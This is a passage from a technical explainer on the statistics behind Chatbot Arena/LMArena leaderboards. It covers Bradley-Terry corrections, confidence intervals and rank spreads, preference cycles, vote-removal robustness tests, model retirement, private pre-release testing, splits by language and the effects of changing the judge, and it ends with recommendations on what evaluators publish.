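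logistic( s(i) − s(j) + β·x + α·d + δ·o )

The extra terms are:

- β·x, the effect of style. The features in x measure differences between the two answers, such as length and formatting, and the fit estimates how much each one matters.
- α·d, the advantage of being on the left in a battle that began as a direct chat. The feature d, which Arena calls is_direct_battle, is 1 for those battles and 0 for the rest.
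- δ·o, the advantage of coming from the same organisation as the model that gave the earlier answers in the chat. A natural coding for this feature, same_org_indicator, is 1 if only the left-hand model has that advantage, −1 if only the right-hand one does, and 0 otherwise.

If α were 0.1, for example, the left-hand model would win 52.5% of direct-chat battles between two equal models. The fit would attribute the extra 2.5 percentage points to position and give the models equal scores.

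Each correction assumes that its bias is equally strong everywhere. If voters favoured continuity more for one company's models than for another's, a single δ would remove only the average effect. The corrections also don't adjust for the new mix of prompts. More coding questions can change which model wins a pair, and so create or remove a cycle like Condorcet's.

Adjusting for a model's average style, like adjusting for its average answer length, can change the ranking but can't remove a cycle. Whether to adjust for style depends on what the ranking is for. In its post on factuality, Arena argues that rewarding style isn't wrong, because good formatting helps people understand an answer, but it worries more that style can hide errors. The effects of style also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry, without style adjustment, the default for its search leaderboard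 after finding that style affected search votes differently.

### Confidence intervals without resampling

Until July 2025, Arena estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many new data sets at random from the existing votes, refits the scores each time and measures how much they vary. It now calculates the intervals directly from one fit. The estimated variance of the scores is

H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / T

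where T is the number of battles, H measures how sharply the loss curves around the best fit, and G measures how much the slope of the loss varies from vote to vote. Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If Bradley-Terry is correct and all votes have equal weight, G equals H and the formula reduces to the usual H⁻¹ / T. If the model is wrong, the two differ, but the formula still gives the right variance in large samples.

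Chiang and colleagues note this advantage in their paper, but they chose the sandwich method over the bootstrap because its intervals were narrower in large samples. They chose it more than a year before the switch recorded in the changelog. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The simulated votes came from a Bradley-Terry model, so the simulations didn't test the method on cyclic data. Arena found that the two methods gave very similar intervals on its own votes. The sandwich method also takes much less computation, and together with other changes it made Arena-Rank over 30 times as fast as the old code.

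Like the intervals discussed earlier, these measure only sampling error, not how far a pair's fitted win rate is from its actual one.

### Raw rank and rank spread

The leaderboard sorts models by score and gives each a unique position, which Arena calls its raw rank. Beside it, Arena reports a rank spread, the best and worst rank a model could have given the confidence intervals of all models. Arena defines the two ends as follows:

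- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower endpoint is above this model's upper endpoint.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper endpoint is above this model's lower endpoint.

In the running example, with the average score set to zero and 100 verdicts per pair, the 95% intervals are about ±31 points for the scores of A, B and C, and about ±36 points for D's.

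| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 78 | 47 to 109 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 49 | 18 to 80 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| A | 40 | 9 to 71 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| D | −168 | −204 to −132 | 4 | 4 |

Arena treats models as tied if their spreads overlap, so A, B and C tie and D is last. The 2024 paper used only the best rank, which would have put A, B and C joint first.

Rank spreads can be wide in practice. In the sample output published with Arena-Rank, based on votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first, with an interval of 1118 to 1131. Grok 4 is third with 1093 points, but its interval is 1078 to 1108, and its rank spread is 2 to 8 among the ten models shown.

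Rank spreads can show two models as tied even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant. If each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 6 points and the errors are independent, the models count as tied until they are 12 points apart, although a difference of 8.5 points would already be significant at the 95% level.

The intervals can be too narrow for the leaderboard as a whole. In the sample output, each interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which gives 95% coverage for one model at a time. Of 427 such intervals, about 21 would miss the true score on average. Chiang and colleagues point out that a guarantee for the whole ranking requires wider intervals that contain all the scores at once, and they reported both kinds.

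### What the leaderboard does with a cycle

The fit gives each model one score even when the votes form a cycle, and the published results don't show the cycle. In the running example, a reader would see B in first place and three overlapping spreads. Three equally good models with no real cycle could produce the same spreads.

More votes would remove the overlap but not the cycle. With 10,000 votes per pair and the same win rates, the intervals would shrink to about 3 points either way. Each spread would then contain a single rank, with B first, C second, A third and D fourth. The leaderboard would look settled, even though third-placed A would have beaten first-placed B in 6,000 of 10,000 votes and lost to C in 5,500.

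Arena's standard output includes no cyclic share, curl or test of fit, so readers could not tell from it whether the votes contain cycles. The results shown on LMArena's package page list each competitor's rating, lower and upper bounds, and variance. The November 2026 overview table lists rank, score, cost per task and price. The rank spread and confidence intervals measure sampling error. None of the posts that Arena (2026) lists between February and October is about cycles.

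The omission may not matter much for the overall order. Tang and colleagues found that one score per model captured most of what was predictable in a large set of Arena votes. But many of the top models are only a few points apart, so a cyclic effect too small to matter elsewhere could decide their order. Arena releases some of its votes, so outsiders can check those votes with HodgeRank. Publishing the win rate and number of votes for every pair would let readers check the full leaderboard.

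### Better models of ties and correlations

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the statistical model. The first concerns ties, which Chiang and colleagues counted as half a win for each side. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models described earlier use a single parameter for how common ties are, and their errors on ties exceeded 10% on Arena's data.

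Some pairs of models tie more often than their scores would suggest, for instance because they give similar answers. A separate tie parameter for every pair would be too many to estimate reliably, so Ameli and colleagues build each one from a few numbers per model:

η(i, j) = g(i)·φ(j) + g(j)·φ(i)

Here g(i) is a short list of numbers fitted for model i, and φ(i) is a list of the same length fixed in advance. For 100 models and lists of length one, this method needs 100 tie parameters instead of 4,950. It reduced the error in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude and also fitted wins and losses much better.

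The second change allows the models' performances to be correlated. It returns to Thurstone's idea that a model's performance varies from one comparison to the next. If μ(i) is the average performance of model i, the log-odds of a win, leaving out ties, become

(μ(i) − μ(j)) / √s(i, j), where s(i, j) = var(i) + var(j) − 2·cov(i, j)

Two models that tend to do well on the same prompts have a high covariance and a small s(i, j), so a given difference in average performance produces a more lopsided result. Ameli and colleagues use the fitted correlations to group models into tiers of similar performance.

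This second model can represent some soft intransitivity, because the same difference in averages no longer has to produce the same win rate. It still can't represent a cycle, because the denominator is always positive and so the model with the higher average is always the favourite. To match the running example, A's average would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's, which is impossible. The tie parameters don't make a cycle possible either, since η(i, j) is the same for both models in a pair.

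### Factuality and predicted votes

Arena made two additions in July 2026 that supplement human votes with automated judgments. The first is an optional ranking that combines preference with factual accuracy. Arena extracts checkable claims from the answers in a sample of battles, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average wins the factuality comparison, by a margin that depends on the gap. One set of scores then minimises

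(1 − w) · loss on human votes + w · loss on factuality results

plus a small penalty on large scores, with w set to 25% by default. Arena had checked about 130,000 text battles at launch and found only a weak correlation between factuality and human preference.

The rules for answers without checkable claims also introduce some intransitivity. An answer with no claims ties with one whose claims are true on the whole and beats one whose claims are false on the whole. Suppose the claims in one answer are 90% likely to be true on average, those in a second are 70% likely, and a third answer makes none. The first beats the second, but both tie with the third, so no set of scores reproduces all three results. At least one answer makes claims in 76% of text battles, but the remaining battles also affect the fitted scores.

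The second addition, AutoEval, gives a new model a score before people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model, which assigns a number to each answer, on millions of past votes. AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. It then converts the difference between the numbers for the new answer and the existing one into a probability that the new model wins. AutoEval adds these predicted votes to the human votes on other models and calculates scores as usual. This takes under an hour, and Arena labels the result as an AutoEval score until enough people have voted.

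The reward model scores each answer separately, so its scores for a prompt always fit a single scale. This means AutoEval can't reproduce a cycle in people's preferences between three answers. It can still produce cycles across prompts, as Condorcet's voters did, if it ranks the models differently on different prompts.

Arena tested AutoEval on models released after the reward model's training data ended in April 2026. The predicted scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from human votes. AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when two models were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. This is good enough to place a new model roughly, but the models in fifth to fifteenth place on the November leaderboard were all within 14 points of each other.

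### Agent Arena's behavioural signals

Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, doesn't use pairwise votes at all. It ranks models that carry out longer tasks with tools, such as writing software or analysing files. Each session uses one randomly assigned main model, and Arena records how the session goes. One week of data covered 160,480 tasks. The first leaderboard used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
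- whether the user praised the work more than they complained about it
- whether the model fixed mistakes when the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from errors on the command line
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

For each signal, a model's score is its average result minus the average over an equal mix of all the models. Random assignment makes this a fair estimate of the model's effect, because no model systematically gets easier tasks. Arena gives recent sessions more weight and averages the scores across signals to produce one ranking.

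A single signal can't produce a cycle, because it gives each model one average and averages can always be ranked. But different signals can conflict. If three signals ranked three models as Condorcet's voters ranked their candidates, each model would beat one of the others on two of the three signals. Averaging the signals settles such a conflict by the size of the differences, so the ranking depends on which signals Arena includes and how it scales them.

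The ranking also depends on how Arena defines each signal. The original measure of steerability counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a correction, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge. On 12 October, it replaced the command-line signal, which had the same flaw, with one that counts failures per command, and reported that many models had shifted. Arena updated the signals again on 18 November.

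## Testing how stable a published ranking is

Arena's confidence intervals and rank spreads account only for chance in the votes it collected. Removing a few unusual votes, adding or removing models, or using different people or a different language model as judges can also change a ranking. An evaluator can test for each of these separately, and a ranking that passes one test may fail another.

### Resampling the votes

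The bootstrap, which Arena once used for its confidence intervals, can also measure how often resampled data produce the same ranking. In the running example, with 100 verdicts drawn for each pair, B comes first in about 84% of the resampled data sets, and the complete order B, C, A, D appears in about 54%.

With 1,000 verdicts per pair and the same win rates, B would come first almost every time, but resampling would reproduce the cycle too.

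Votes from the same person tend to be alike, so treating them as independent makes a ranking look more stable than it is. An evaluator can correct for this by resampling voters, keeping each person's votes together, instead of resampling single votes. Outsiders can't always do this with Arena's data. The votes that Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* don't identify the voter.

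### Removing the most influential votes

A stricter test is to find the few verdicts whose removal would change the ranking most. In the running example, B has 190 wins and C has 175. Deleting 16 of B's 70 wins over C, or 2.7% of the 600 verdicts, puts C in first place. Deleting 16 verdicts at random would almost never do this.

A real leaderboard has far too many possible sets of votes to check them all. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use an approximation to find a promising set and then test that set exactly. To check the top k models, their method follows these steps:

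1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Pair each model in the top k with each model outside it, and start with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate how much removing each vote would narrow the gap between the two models.
4. Remove the votes with the largest estimates, up to a chosen share of the data, such as 1%.
5. Refit the scores. If the two models have swapped places, the top k has changed. If not, try the next pair.

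The approximation in step 3 avoids a separate refit for every vote. It gives each vote a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the gap changes as that weight falls. In a Bradley-Terry fit, removing vote v narrows i's lead over j by about

(e(i) − e(j))ᵀ H⁻¹ x(v) · (y(v) − p(v))

Here x(v) is the vote's row in the logistic regression described earlier. The result y(v) is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p(v) is the first model's fitted probability of winning. The vector e(i) picks out i's score, and H is the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all the votes. The last factor, y(v) − p(v), is largest in size for upsets, so a strong model's loss to a weak one can have an unusually large influence.

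In the running example, removing one of B's wins over C narrows the 29-point gap between them by about 1.75 points. The approximation therefore predicts that 17 removals would reverse their order, but an exact refit shows that 16 are enough.

Because of the refit, every reversal the method reports is real. But the method can miss others, since several votes may have a large effect together even if none does alone. Fewer votes than the method finds may therefore be enough to change the ranking.

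Huang, Shen and colleagues applied the method to public data from Chatbot Arena, its offshoots for images, web development and search, and MT-bench. The last column of the table shows how many removals changed the set of models in first place. It uses the ranks that Arena derived from bootstrap intervals, which allow several models to share first place.

| Data set | Judges | Votes | Removed to change the top score | Share | Removed to change the first-place set |
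|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

Lower places on Chatbot Arena were just as fragile. Removing a single vote changed the top ten or the top 20, and removing three changed the top five, but changing the top three required removing 29. Rankings based on human judges were not consistently more or less robust than those based on language-model judges.

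### Near-ties and clear leaders

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were preview versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores, and removing just two votes changed which one came first. In both votes, one of the previews had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. When Huang, Shen and colleagues left out all the second-placed model's matches, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they left out the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63, still only 0.1% of the votes.

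MT-bench was much more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this is because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. It has only six models, so wider gaps between them could also explain the difference. Basketball rankings are fragile too, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

A near-tie usually shows up in the confidence intervals as well. But removing a small share of the votes can change the leader even when the bootstrap shows no close rival. On Webdev Arena, one model was alone in first place but lost the lead when the test removed 160 votes, or 1.5% of the total.

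If the running example had 10,000 verdicts per pair and the same win rates, B's lead over C would be far larger than its sampling error, and resampling would always put B first. B would have 1,500 more wins than C, so removing 1,501 of B's wins over C would put C ahead. That is 2.5% of the 60,000 verdicts, almost the same share as before. More verdicts reduce the sampling error but don't widen the gap in win rates, so the share that must be removed to reverse the ranking hardly changes.

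A reversal under this test doesn't show that the published order is wrong or that the removed votes were mistakes. Huang, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about the two deciding votes, and it preferred the other answer both times. This is weak evidence of error, because the method selects surprising losses by one model. Other models have surprising losses too, and deleting only one model's surprising losses would bias the ranking in that model's favour.

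The test also doesn't measure how likely a reversal is. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, Chatbot Arena's leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The leaders of all the other data sets stayed first every time. A removal test is most useful for finding positions in the ranking that depend on very few votes and identifying those votes so that someone can read them.

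The Chatbot Arena votes in this test come from the GPT-4 era. The newer set that Moondra and colleagues analysed covers models up to July 2025 and has a clearer leader. In their fit to all the votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads an earlier preview of the same model by 30 points, but the models in third to seventh place are within five points of each other. First place would probably be harder to overturn in this set, but the places just below it could still depend on very few votes. The same is probably true of the current leaderboard, where places five to fifteen were within 14 points of each other in November 2026.

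The removal test used an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, without the reweighting Arena now uses. With that reweighting, an upset between two models that are rarely compared would have more effect than it did in the test.

A related risk is that people deliberately add votes to change a ranking. Earlier work cited by Huang, Shen and colleagues found that a few hundred such votes could change the top places on Chatbot Arena.

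### Adding and retiring models

Another test leaves out one model at a time and ranks the others again. If one set of scores fit all the win rates exactly, this could never reorder the remaining models. In the running example, it does so in two cases out of four:

| Model left out | Order of the rest | Change from B, C, A, D |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | None |
| B | C, A, D | None |
| C | A, B, D | A passes B |
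| D | B, A, C | A passes C |

The set of models on a live leaderboard changes often. Arena's changelog lists five additions to the text leaderboard between 1 and 26 October 2026. Each added model gives some older models new opponents, which can change how the older models rank relative to each other.

Retiring a model has a less visible effect, because it can no longer be compared with models released later. Suppose A had been retired before C was released. They would have no verdicts against each other, only 200 each against B and D. A won 125 of its 200 and C won 120, so A would rank above C by about 20 points. When the 100 verdicts between A and C are included, which C won 55-45, C ranks above A.

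Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised this problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Chatbot Arena that used two million battles and covered 243 public models. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They found that Arena had officially listed 47 models as retired but had almost stopped showing 205, without telling the developers. Of those 205, 64% had openly available weights.

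They argue that such removals undermine three assumptions behind Arena's scores: that the sample of matches is unbiased, that results are transitive, and that a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. With fewer links, a score depends on fewer opponents. If users start asking harder questions after a model is removed, its votes come from a different mix of prompts than its successors' votes.

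In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, says that a public list records every model retired from battles. Arena can still retire a model if its developer has released a newer one in the same series, or if several developers offer models that are cheaper and strictly better. The list shows which comparisons have stopped, but it doesn't replace the missing votes.

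Some models also appeared far more often than others. From January to March 2025, some models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that proprietary models received 61.4% of all the data, open-weight models 29.7%, and fully open-source models 8.9%.

Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The two open categories in the audit add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena didn't deny showing some models more often, but said it favours the best models, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users.

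The 2026 policy still allows extra battles for new and leading public models, and unreleased models can appear in up to 80% of battles. Even after reweighting, models that rarely appear will have noisier scores.

### Private tests and selective reporting

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Singh, Nan and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. A developer could publish the version with the best score and keep the other results private.

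Publishing only the best score from several versions tends to overstate quality, even if every version is equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores usually benefited from luck. If two identical models have scores with independent standard errors of 10 points, the higher score will be 5.6 points too high on average. With ten identical models, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

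To test this on the real site, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and so gave no evidence of different performance. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two scores benefits from chance differences between them.

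The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh, Nan and colleagues, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average, though a summary in their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

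These estimates measure different things. If the versions really differ in quality, most of the gain may come from finding a better model, which doesn't mislead readers, and the rest comes from luck. If 50 versions were identical and each had a standard error of 5 points, luck alone would produce a gain of about 11 points. That is small relative to the whole scale, but it would be enough to pass several models in the crowded part of the current leaderboard.

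Fresh votes reduce the bias. If Arena adds 3,000 new votes to the 3,000 that a developer used to choose a version, the inflation falls by about half, and it disappears if Arena also drops the old votes. In its reply, Arena promised to label scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The 2026 policy covers every model that was tested anonymously before release, but specifies only "enough fresh votes", without a number.

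Singh, Nan and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit private tests, for example to three at a time for each developer. Arena still shares these results only with the developer, who may withdraw a model during testing, and it sets no limit beyond what its system can handle. Arena argues that every developer has the same right to test. It says it evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

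A published score can also belong to a different model from the one available to the public. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and that it would add the public version and update its rules. A developer that releases a model early on Arena must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the planned public version. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it is retested.

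The audit's last criticism is that developers can train on the prompts they collect. When Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment does show that training on prompts similar to a test's can greatly improve a model's result on that test, an effect that resampling the votes would not reveal.

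### Voters who speak different languages

A ranking that combines all voters can depend on how many come from each group. Of the 100 judges in the first section, 30 ranked the top three models C, A, B. If D is left out, total wins give the order B, A, C. Doubling the number of judges who prefer C, A, B to 60 would reverse that order to C, A, B, even though A would still beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A.

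Moondra and colleagues looked for such differences in 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They conclude that the combined ranking is largely misleading and that its top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 53%.

Their own fit doesn't support the second claim. The first model scores 1144 and the fiftieth 876, so on the usual 400-point scale the first should win 82% of the time. The 53% comes from using a different scale to convert a 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's website in May 2026. On the 400-point scale, a 50-point gap means 57%. Models with a nearly even win rate can also be statistically distinguishable, since with about 1,110 votes on a pair, a 53% result is two standard errors from even.

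Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same pair offsets each one (their abstract says nearly two-thirds). But many votes cancel out whenever contests are fairly close. In the running example, 60% of the verdicts cancel out, although D is clearly last.

They fitted separate rankings for languages, language families, types of task and combinations of these. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last of the 52 models on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, such as Arabic and Hausa. Rankings by language had much wider gaps between scores than the combined ranking and better predicted votes in those languages.

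Small samples could produce much of this pattern. Some groups had only 50 votes, fewer than the number of models, and Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. A model that wins its only two matches can get an extreme score, and the ranking will then match the two wins it was fitted to. Random groups of votes showed narrower gaps, which is some evidence that language matters, but the comparison is fair only if the random groups were equally small. A better test would fit a ranking to some of a language's votes and check whether it predicts the rest better than the combined ranking does.

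Some groups also lacked the comparisons needed to put their models in a single order. Among Italian creative-writing votes, for instance, an experimental Llama 4 model beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an experimental Amazon Nova model, but neither model in the first pair was compared with either model in the second. The fit still placed all four in a single order.

Moondra and colleagues propose a small portfolio of rankings as an alternative to a single one. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability. At the same threshold, five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, while the single combined ranking covered 21%. However, a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it, so high coverage doesn't show that the rankings explain voters' preferences. For example, a ranking and its exact reverse, both with large gaps between scores, would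 cover every vote. Publishing separate rankings for groups with enough votes is the useful part of the proposal, because readers can choose the one closest to their own use.

The source of votes also affects a ranking. Arena leaves out battles that began as direct chats if the user skips the vote, so all the votes from this source are decisive. An evaluator can check the effect of adding a source by fitting the old and new votes separately and comparing the resulting rankings.

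### Changing the judge

Switching judges can change a ranking much more than its error bars suggest. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) cites a case from the Arena-Hard leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79.0% (±2 points) with one judge and 49.1% (±2.5 points) with another, which dropped it from second place to eighth. The margins account for the limited number of prompts but not for the choice of judge.

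Kargi and Salinas propose intervals that account for the difference between a language-model judge and human voters. Eight language models each judged about 25,000 Chatbot Arena battles among 55 models that also had ratings from human votes. The judges scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both presentation orders. Each battle's score was the average difference between its two answers' scores.

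The usual method turns s into a win, a loss or a tie. The rankings were close to the human ones, with Spearman correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but the ratings differed from the human ones by 46 points on average. The ratings were too high for strong models and too low for weak ones, because a narrow preference counted as much as a decisive one. Kargi and Salinas therefore replace each verdict with a probability, logistic(β · s), and choose β to match human votes on other models. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points and hardly changed the rankings.

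They then use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on earlier cases. For each of n models with both kinds of rating, they calculate

|rating from the judge − rating from people| / standard error of the judge's rating

and sort the results. For 90% intervals, they take the value in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q. A new model's interval is its rating from the judge plus or minus q standard errors. With 27 earlier models, q is the second-largest value. If q were 4 and the new model's standard error were 9 points, the interval would extend 36 points either side.

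In tests on models left out of the calculation, the 90% intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the judge. Their typical width was 74 to 143 points, compared with 132 to 261 points when the method used plain wins, losses and ties. Even 74 points is more than twice the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, so the method can't order the leaders. It can show roughly where a new model belongs without any human votes on it.

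The 90% guarantee is an average over models, so it may not hold for a particular kind of model. It also assumes that the new model is exchangeable with the earlier ones, as if drawn at random from the same group. A new model that is much stronger, or that a judge favours because it comes from the same family, may violate this assumption. Kargi and Salinas advise recalculating the errors when the models or prompts change. The intervals are also only as meaningful as the human ratings they are meant to predict, which may hide a cycle in people's preferences.

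### What to publish with a ranking

Readers can repeat most of these tests if the evaluator publishes the following:

- **Results for every pair:** the win rate, the number of verdicts and ties, and how the evaluator chose the pairs.
- **Judges:** who voted and in which languages, or the exact version and prompt of the judge model. For a judge model, include its error against human ratings on models left out of the calibration.
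- **Calculation:** the code, the treatment of ties, any weights or adjustments, and a dated record of changes. If there is a fixed baseline, include the rankings from other baselines.
- **Sampling error:** confidence intervals for the differences between neighbouring models and the range of ranks each could have, with votes grouped by voter where possible.
- **Fit:** the cyclic share, how large a share noise alone would produce, and any pair in which the lower-ranked model won head to head.
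- **Influential votes:** the smallest number of removals found to change first place and the top five, beside the results of random removal.
- **Models:** the order after leaving out each model in turn, and a dated list of additions and retirements.
- **Groups of voters and prompts:** separate rankings for groups with enough votes, tested on votes that the fit didn't use.
- **Private tests:** how many versions each developer tried, all their scores, and whether votes from before release still count.
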